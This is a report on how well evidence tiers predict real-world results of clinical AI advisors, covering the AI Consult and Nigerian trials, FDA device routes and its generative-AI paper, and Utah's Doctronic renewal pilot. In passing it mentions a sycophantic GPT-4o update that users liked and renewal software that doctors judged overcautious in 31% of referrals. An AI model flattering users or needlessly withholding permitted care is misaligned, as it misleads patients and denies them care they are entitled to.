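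The panel also rated the notes of 2,000 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for an appropriate treatment plan. The 2025 ratings had therefore correctly predicted that a different panel would also prefer the notes written with the tool.

### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

It is harder to say whether those ratings also predict better health. The figures from the 2025 study imply that reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most of the errors that reviewers notice must have no detectable effect within two weeks. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*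 that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up with little treatment, so even much better reasoning may barely change their outcomes.

Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and a 13% cut in errors cut failures by 13%, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.74%. By the standard formula, detecting that change would take about 43,000 patients per arm, or about 64,000 after the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician. The investigators had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, which needed only about 4,500 per arm.

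The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but a reduction of the size suggested by the earlier ratings is well within its range. The trial therefore does not show that those ratings were wrong.

The two studies also tested different ways of using the tool. Both used the second version of AI Consult with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the trial used a later release of the model. Coaching and rankings were central to the 2025 result, but the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. A good result with coaching does not show how the same software will perform without it. In the 2025 study, visits took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, while the median in the trial was 11 minutes in both arms. This suggests that clinicians in the trial spent less time on the warnings, though the two studies may have measured time differently.

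### How much harm the trial could have missed

The investigators call the tool safe in the trial's abstract, but in the discussion they warn that finding no difference in harm does not show that the two arms were equally safe. They had set no non-inferiority margin for safety.

The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so one more per 1,000 would mean about 400 extra failures a year.

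The uncertainty is greater for serious events. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the range ran from 0.30 to 1.94. That range is consistent with the tool preventing most of these deaths and admissions, or with it causing about three more per 1,000 patients.

Reviewers attributed none of these serious events to AI Consult. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious harm caused by the tool could still be as high as 1 in 1,560 patients. That bound holds only if the reviewers could recognise such harm, which is hard when the tool's mistake is an omission. Korom and colleagues describe three safety reports in which AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one about a drug unsafe in early pregnancy.

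During the trial, the panel considered 31 of 1,000 replies from the tool with red warnings somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and another 11 plainly so. Clinicians could ignore the tool's advice, but the panel thought their decision to follow or reject it was unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

### Reviewers who saw the patient

Everyone who rated AI Consult's effect on diagnoses and treatment plans worked from written notes. If a clinician doesn't ask about a symptom, the note can still look complete and the plan sensible. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem when they tested a different tool in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*

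At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined patients and wrote care plans. A language model commented on each plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice put nobody at risk. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

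The study covered 660 visits. In the early visits, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings from the last 491. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that figure by less than one percentage point. The revised plans had small improvements, such as fewer missing medicines, but also more tests that the physicians considered useless.

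Academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 patients, chosen mostly because the physicians had seen serious problems in the plan or large changes after the advice. The reviewers judged the revised plan less harmful for about 38% of patients and the original less harmful for 13%. The physicians who had met these patients leaned slightly the other way, judging the revised plan less harmful for 34% and the original less harmful for 41%. Only the physicians' preference could easily be due to chance.

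Either group may have been right. They disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academic doctors had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better. The physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them.

Laboratory tests offer a check that does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom neither clinician would have tested. After seeing the model's advice, health workers made these changes:

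| Condition | Change in tests ordered | Results of those tests |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 removed | 30 negative, 1 positive |
| Urinary infection | 15 added | 14 negative, 1 positive |
| Anaemia | 27 added | 26 negative, 1 positive |

Dropping the malaria tests saved money and did little harm, although the one positive case was missed because a health worker misapplied correct advice. The extra anaemia tests were poorly targeted. About 4% of them were positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested everyone with symptoms. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

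The health workers were much more enthusiastic than these results justify. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. At Penda, every clinician with the tool who answered the 2025 survey said it improved care. Users' approval was a poor guide to results here, as it had been for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Requiring health workers to approve each suggestion removed only a little of the bad advice. Measured against the physician's own plan, 53% of the model's suggested changes were improvements, compared with 58% of the changes that health workers adopted.

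Poor information explains part of the result. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The study gives a good reason to have someone examine the patient before treating a better note as better care. It does not rule out that AI Consult's better-rated notes reflected better care, because it measured no patient outcomes and its tool was a prototype.

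### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls, in which a company withdraws or corrects a product already on the market, allow a comparison across hundreds of products. They are a rough measure of safety in use and do not measure benefit.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (range 1.6 to 4.7).

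The type of validation seemed to matter less than whether the company reported any. Recalled devices averaged 3.4 recalls each with no reported validation, 1.9 with a retrospective study and 2.0 with a prospective one. These averages leave out devices that were never recalled, so they are weak evidence about which type of validation prevents recalls.

Other differences between the devices could also explain the link with validation:

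- Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues adjusted for company type, but not for how many units were in use, and a product with more users has more chances to reveal a fault.
- They took each device's validation status from public FDA summaries. A company may have tested a device without the summary mentioning it.
- At least 27 recalls involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a test of the software's advice would probably not have revealed.
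- Some companies may be quicker than others to report and correct a fault. A recall can be a sign of good monitoring as well as of a bad product.

A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. At any given time, devices with no information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to be recalled as those with published studies, but the uncertainty range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Together, the two analyses give some reason to worry about a device with no published testing, but they don't show that requiring a particular study would have prevented the recalls.

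### Results by tier

The table combines these findings with results from earlier tests, such as the Oxford experiment with chatbots and the evaluations of the Epic sepsis model. The last column rates the evidence about whether each tier predicts results in use. That evidence can be weak even if the tier itself is a rigorous kind of study.

| Evidence tier | What it forecast well | What it missed about safety | What it missed about benefit | Strength of the evidence |
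|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective validation | Ranking of later patients at the same hospital, when the data stayed similar | Faults in live data, such as the wrong image format | Whether patients did better; nearly half of the systems in 86 trials brought no improvement | Moderate: many systems, but few followed through to outcomes |
| External validation | Ranking of patients at similar hospitals | Wrong risk estimates and unsuitable alert thresholds at the next site | Whether staff would act on the output | Strong for accuracy, weak for outcomes |
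| Silent mode | Data faults and the number of alerts on live cases | Harm from staff following bad advice | Whether staff would act on good advice | Weak: few published trials, mostly limited to technical measures |
| Simulation study | Little that anyone has checked; simulated patients weakly predicted which level of care people chose | Pilots' slow or wrong responses, until engineers measured them | How badly people would do with a chatbot that did well alone | Moderate for simulated users, weak for patient outcomes |
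| Randomized trial with a process endpoint | Later reviewers' preference for notes written with AI Consult | Sycophancy in a GPT-4o update that users liked | Whether better-rated plans led to better health | Moderate: consistent results, but from few systems |
| Randomized trial with an outcome endpoint | Large effects on the people and software version tested | Harms too rare for the size of the trial | Benefits too small or too slow for the trial to detect | Strong within the trial, weak for later versions and other places |

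## What medical regulators require before release

Most AI medical devices entered the American market with no more evidence than retrospective validation. The FDA reviews software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines how a product reaches the market.

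### Routes to the American market

The most common route for AI is 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, called the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, so it goes through De Novo review. Later products can then use it as their predicate. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

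| Route | What the company must show | Usual evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | Technical tests, often with retrospective validation |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new kind of device | A study of accuracy, sometimes prospective |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | Clinical studies, often prospective |
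| Exempt decision support | Nothing, if the software meets the legal conditions | None required by the FDA |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that reached the market up to 2023. Of these, 668 (96.7%) used the 510(k) route, 20 used De Novo and three had premarket approval. Only 53% reported a study, and six of those studies were randomized trials. Among devices with a clear data source, 83% relied on retrospective data alone.

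Some devices reach patients with no clinical testing of their own. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8% of devices in its field had no such testing, 68.6% had a retrospective analysis, and 8.6% had a formal trial. Skipping a new study can be reasonable when a company makes a small change to a product it has already tested, but small losses can add up over a series of products. If each product may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predicate, the earlier product it is compared with, the fifth product could be 8 points less sensitive than the first, even though every comparison was acceptable.

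### Decision support that escapes review

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
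4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA updated its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) summarises two of its main tests: whether the software supports a professional's judgment instead of replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can check the reasoning. The update also relaxed a rule from the 2022 version, which treated software that gave a single specific recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

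The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can check advice will catch the bad advice. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult gives some reason to doubt this, since reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions to follow or reject the AI's advice were unjustified.

Software that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption, but a general chatbot can avoid review because the FDA judges a product by its maker's intended use. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's remit. One lawyer it interviewed said that most generative AI companies were sticking to uses that device rules don't cover, such as administrative work, until the FDA clarified what it would require.

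Officials and consultants disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI device. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. But *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (Innolitics, 2026) cites UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions, which may explain why the government does not count UpDoc as generative.

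### Three devices in 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (PLOS Digital Health, 2026), Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected the trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries and looked for publications from those trials. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name alongside outcomes such as death or readmission.

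| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised AI devices | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes here include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured only accuracy or another stand-in for health, and 25 enrolled 500 people or fewer. The count of 34 may be slightly too high, because the study's breakdown lists four of the trials as retrospective.

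The count probably misses many trials too. It includes a trial mainly if the FDA summary mentions it, and a company may run a trial after clearance or leave it out of the summary. For example, the software used in the breast-screening trial MASAI has FDA clearance, but the trial ran only in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues list no trial from a single country outside the United States, so they seem to have missed it. They found trials for just three of 1,059 radiology devices. Antonissen and colleagues, who searched the literature on European radiology products, found evidence of something beyond accuracy for 31%. The two figures measure different things, but a gap that wide suggests that the results depend heavily on where researchers look.

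The count therefore shows how little outcome evidence a hospital can find by starting from the FDA's public records. It does not show that only three devices help patients, or that the other 1,354 are unsafe. It also does not show that AI is worse than other technology, because Abulibdeh and colleagues did not compare the AI devices with ordinary ones.

There is also a good argument that many of these devices need no outcome trial. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber does what a technician already does by hand. If the software is as accurate as the technician and doctors know how to use the measurement, a trial measuring deaths would add little. Industry groups made the general point in an earlier consultation, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, calling for mandatory studies after release for high-risk devices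 and lighter oversight for low-risk administrative ones.

This argument is right about measuring tools but much weaker for an alert or a treatment suggestion, whose value depends on what somebody does next. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the devices by risk or autonomy, so their data don't show how many belong in each group. If only one device in ten needed outcome evidence, that would be about 136 devices, and the three outcome studies found would cover only 2% of them. Even if the search missed nine outcome studies for every one it found, about 78% of those devices would still lack one.

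Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages: retrospective validation on varied data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and, after clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patient-centred outcomes. A trial of 2,000 is too small for many advisors. With two equal arms and the usual 80% power, it can detect a fall in bad outcomes from 20% to about 15%. If only 2% of patients have a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan clinics, the rate would have to fall to about 0.6% for the trial to detect the change reliably.

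### The FDA's grid for generative AI

The FDA acknowledges that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks give a useful baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in real use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. Generative AI makes this problem worse because users can type anything and the answers can vary.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA's web page for the paper states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations about evidence. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only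 years after that, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The paper places each function of a product on a grid. One axis describes what the software does, in four steps:

- It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- It directs someone towards an action, such as going to an emergency department.
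- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts alone.

The other axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Among systems that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

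Several details make the grid harder to game. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a reply does not make it less directive. The FDA would judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, since a chat that opens with general information can end in an instruction. Software for patients might count as riskier because patients are less able to spot a mistake. Sending too many people to hospital and sending too few both count as errors.

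The grid ranks risks, but Covington points out that it leaves open how much evidence a product needs at each position, how positions relate to Classes I to III, and which functions count as devices. The FDA would have to attach evidence requirements to each position before the grid could work as an evidence ladder.

### Competency assessment

The FDA is considering an approach to pre-release evidence modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Exams cannot cover every case a medical student might meet, so students also work under supervision afterwards. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's reason for borrowing the idea: generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for representative testing to be practical.

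The exam is benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests without patients. They would cover the finished product as users will meet it, not the underlying model alone. Innolitics list ten elements in four groups:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within the intended use; admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
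| Generalizability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions; results for different groups of people |
| Agentic conduct | Safe planning; noticing when a tool fails; stopping for human approval before an irreversible step |

A product can fail by refusing too much or by answering too freely. Experts who mark the answers should be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and so should any language model used as a marker. The paper also acknowledges that public question sets have well-known weaknesses, such as leakage.

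Clinical confirmation then tests whether the benchmark results hold up with real patients or something close to them. The paper lists five methods, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation on real patients' inputs.
2. Shadow deployment, which is silent mode.
3. Conversations with trained actors playing patients.
4. Clinicians' judgments of the product's output in real cases.
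5. A prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

These evidence tiers nearly match the ones developers already use, though external validation is not a separate step. The FDA says a prospective study might not always be necessary. It also asks how large these studies should be, and suggests comparing open-ended answers with a panel's consensus or with a median clinician.

The order of the middle steps is debatable. An actor who has learned a script may readily supply facts that ordinary users left out in the Oxford chatbot experiment. Clinicians' judgments are the fourth step, but in the Nigerian study, doctors who read the notes and doctors who had examined the patients leaned toward opposite answers on whether the AI's advice had improved care. A product could therefore do well at step four without anyone knowing whether it helps.

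Lenz (2026) makes the more basic criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target* that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are mostly new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Defining in advance what a product with variable outputs must achieve is harder, and the paper does not explain how to do it.

The FDA asks whether AI agents need extra tests or oversight because they act over many steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. It proposes no separate framework for agents and notes that some may not be medical devices.

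The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA submissions, strongly favour this because a study before release tests a version that will soon change. Lenz doubts it will happen, since the agency has made similar offers for other devices and in her experience has been reluctant to honour them. Innolitics do not weigh the drawback that monitoring detects a harm only after people have been exposed to it.

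### What the commenters wanted

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed. Business groups mostly wanted clearer and narrower rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported the two axes as a guide to risk and evidence but opposed using them as a new classification system. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples, and warned that sharp boundaries between cells would encourage companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also rejected the word "competency", preferring tests of specific tasks to any suggestion that a product has general medical skill.

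That last objection has some merit. A doctor's exam results are informative partly because people who can answer hard questions can usually do easier parts of the job too. But in the Oxford experiment, chatbots' exam scores did little to predict how well their users would do. Testing specific tasks avoids assuming that exam skill carries over, but it works only if the product is limited to those tasks.

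Groups representing doctors and hospitals were more concerned with who does the testing. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that these groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because they think developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Outside the formal comments, a medical ethicist and a patients' group told MedTech Dive they wanted stronger monitoring after release and more oversight of consumer chatbots.

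### England and the European Union

England has a scheme that states more openly what evidence each kind of product needs. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what is worth buying, first published its evidence standards framework for digital health technologies in 2018 and extended it to more kinds of AI in 2022. The framework has three tiers:

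- Tier A covers software that saves staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health.
- Tier B covers software that helps people communicate, keep health diaries or live more healthily.
- Tier C covers software that informs or drives clinical decisions, diagnoses or treats.

Higher tiers require more evidence, and products in Tier C need evidence that they are effective. NICE's 2019 edition was especially explicit about study design. For software that diagnoses or treats, the minimum was a good experimental or quasi-experimental study showing better outcomes, and best practice was a randomized trial. Companies could tell from this what study to run, which they cannot yet do from the FDA's grid. But NICE's tiers depend mainly on function, so an advisor on rashes and an advisor on strokes can fall in the same tier. The framework is also advice to buyers, so a product can be sold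 legally without meeting it.

EU law reaches further into decision support than American law does. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. The class depends on the harm a wrong decision could do:

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
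| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Less serious harm | IIa |

All three classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation, which can often draw on existing data. Class III devices generally need a new clinical investigation, but the law does not require it to be randomized. Certification also does not guarantee that buyers can see the evidence, as Antonissen and colleagues found for radiology products.

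The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs a notified body's approval. Manufacturers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year. The Act does not specify what kind of study would show that a system's accuracy is appropriate.

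## Permission in stages and monitoring after release

Most of these regulatory routes end in a single decision about whether a product may be sold. A regulator can instead grant limited permission, collect data, and then widen the permission or withdraw it. This suits AI advisors because some evidence can be collected only once people use them, and the software keeps changing after approval. The drawback is that people use the system before anyone knows how well it works, so the first step has to be small and the conditions for the next step have to be clear.

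### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let AI renew prescriptions. Patients of the company Doctronic prove their identity online and photograph a pill bottle or label. The software checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

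The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, all the parties signed in October 2025. For 12 months the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against these renewals. The agreement has three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share approved, agreement with doctors, technical success |
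| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office says that its clinical pilots usually have to match doctors' decisions at a set numeric rate, and that a pilot that misses a benchmark doesn't advance. Without a published number, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped Doctronic from advancing.

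Accounts of the 250 threshold differ, and the rule has changed. The signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients, while *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), by the law firm Hooper Lundy, gives it as 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The office says the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after its own 250.

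Separate counts for each drug group are safer. With a single count, 250 renewals of common blood-pressure pills could have allowed the software to renew blood thinners on its own before a doctor had checked any of its blood-thinner renewals. But by the rule of three, even 250 renewals without harm are compatible with a harm rate as high as 1.2%. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, the largest contains about 50 drugs, so doctors would check an average of five renewals of each.

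The original list had 192 drugs. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excluded controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Utah has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache drug. The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is not strict, because the same memo proposes blood tests for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone or blood thinners such as apixaban.

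### Evidence before and during the pilot

Doctronic's proposal relied on a study, co-written by the company's founders, that compared its software with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. In at least 18% of cases, the plans matched although the diagnoses did not. Either many urgent complaints get similar treatment whatever their cause, or the standard for a match was lenient. Urgent-care visits also differ from prescription renewals, where the difficulty is spotting the occasional patient who should stop taking a drug.

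Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the state's figures for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one doctor approved 97% of all recommended renewals.

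The 97% figure is generous because second doctors reviewed only the recommendations that the first doctor had not approved, so their reviews could only raise it. If they had also checked the renewals that the first doctor had approved, and had objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations.

The software passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors agreed with this in 69% of those cases and thought it overcautious in 31%.

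About three months after launch, the office reported no serious safety incidents in an update titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had used a published risk scale to rate the cases in which its software and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside security testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops block controlled drugs. That is some reassurance about honest patients, but a patient who wants a drug that a doctor would refuse has a reason to mislead the software, and could do so without technical skill by leaving out a side effect.

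### What agreement with a doctor proves

High agreement, like high accuracy, is easy to achieve when most cases are easy. If 2% of renewal requests are unsafe, a program that renewed everything would agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time. The useful figure is the share of unsafe requests the software catches, but a few hundred ordinary renewals contain too few unsafe requests to measure it.

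The doctors also judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about dizziness, the doctor reading the record would probably miss the problem too. The pharmacy database lists the drugs a patient has collected but not kidney function or blood pressure. The office acknowledges in its memo that such gaps matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats. It still recommended encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their medical records, partly because many renewals by human clinicians rely on equally limited information and about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

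In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the state reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This is a better benchmark than perfect agreement, and it suggests that the software's decisions look much like another doctor's, but it doesn't show that the software or the doctors are right. The reviewers worked for the company, and they were checking a recommendation already made, which is a weaker test than deciding independently.

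Utah could learn more by having some doctors decide from the patient's full record without seeing the AI's recommendation. It could also submit invented requests that contain a known danger, and phone patients a month after renewal to ask what happened. The state has at least started an independent evaluation. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an opinion article in JAMA Health Forum, says the original plan did not include one.

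### The medical board's objection

Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from news reports, their chairman told the Associated Press for ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Eleven of the 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. (The Associated Press dates the letter to March 2026, but the state's reply gives 20 April.)

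The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the board was worried about renewals without adequate clinical oversight, and phase 3 removes most of the checks. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) likewise warns that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

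The state and the board have since set up a working group. In July the pilot was still in phase 1, and the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The initial agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office.

Utah expanded the programme that month. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually operate without human review. Nolla Health may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Expect Fitness offers physical therapy, and August AI renews prescriptions. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

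Starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one. The five-month Doctronic results are weak evidence for letting an AI start treatments, because they cover only renewals and a doctor checked every one. Nolla is limited to mild acne and to creams or gels from an approved list, and that narrow scope is a better argument for letting it start treatments.

Supporters value the pilots for the data they produce. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), argues that the state can measure access, safety, cost and the speed of renewals. But the state cannot attribute an improvement to the software without a comparison group, because patients who seek out an AI service may differ from those who wait for a doctor. The office acknowledges that it does not know how they differ. Randomly offering some applicants a free video visit instead of the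 AI service would give a fair comparison.

### Two other conditional routes

*TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes the FDA's own scheme for using devices before authorisation. The scheme covers digital devices for conditions such as diabetes, chronic pain and depression, used under a clinician's supervision within a new Medicare payment programme. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. It may then decide not to enforce the requirement for authorisation, and possibly the rules on informed consent and ethics review, for their devices.

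In return, the FDA looks for evidence that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help. It also suggests that manufacturers propose performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports, for example every six months. It expects them to eventually apply for ordinary authorisation using the data. Devices that could pose a serious risk are not eligible.

Germany makes payment conditional instead. Its device regulator, BfArM, keeps a list of health apps that doctors can prescribe and public insurers must pay for. Provisional listing, normally for 12 months, is open only to lower-risk apps that meet the safety and data-protection rules but have not yet proved a benefit. The maker runs a comparative study during that time, and BfArM then confirms the listing, removes the app or extends the trial period.

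| | Utah | TEMPO | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement postponed or waived | State licensing rules | FDA authorisation | Proof of benefit before insurers pay |
| Main evidence collected | Agreement with doctors, complaints, known harms | Patient outcomes against agreed goals | A comparative study |
| Time limit | 12 months, with up to two extensions | Discussed with each manufacturer | 12 months, with a possible extension of up to 12 more |

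Most of the German apps whose trial period has ended have stayed on the list. This may mean that the first screening works well, or that the final test is too easy, since makers run their own studies and often rely on patients' reports of how they feel. The German scheme still has the clearest rule of the three, because an app without adequate evidence is removed by default. In Utah, an official has to decide whether unclear results justify an extension, and by then patients may already depend on the service.

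### Logging and drift

Anyone investigating an error after release needs a record of what the system knew, which version was running, what it advised, what people did and what happened to the patient. Doctronic must log every decision point and report monthly on approvals, refusals, agreement with doctors and complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it "becomes aware" of. This condition is weak because a patient with internal bleeding goes to a hospital, which may never contact Doctronic, so a lack of reported harm is informative only if someone is looking for harm.

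Performance can also decline because patients, treatments or record-keeping change, which is known as drift. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods for detecting drift into direct and indirect monitoring. Direct monitoring compares the system's output with the truth, using measures such as sensitivity. Indirect monitoring looks for changes in the inputs or outputs, such as a jump in the average age of patients or in the share of requests approved. Indirect methods give a warning before outcomes are known, but the size of a change in the inputs may not match the harm it does. Only nine of the 39 sources in the review described a method that had been tested or used in a clinic.

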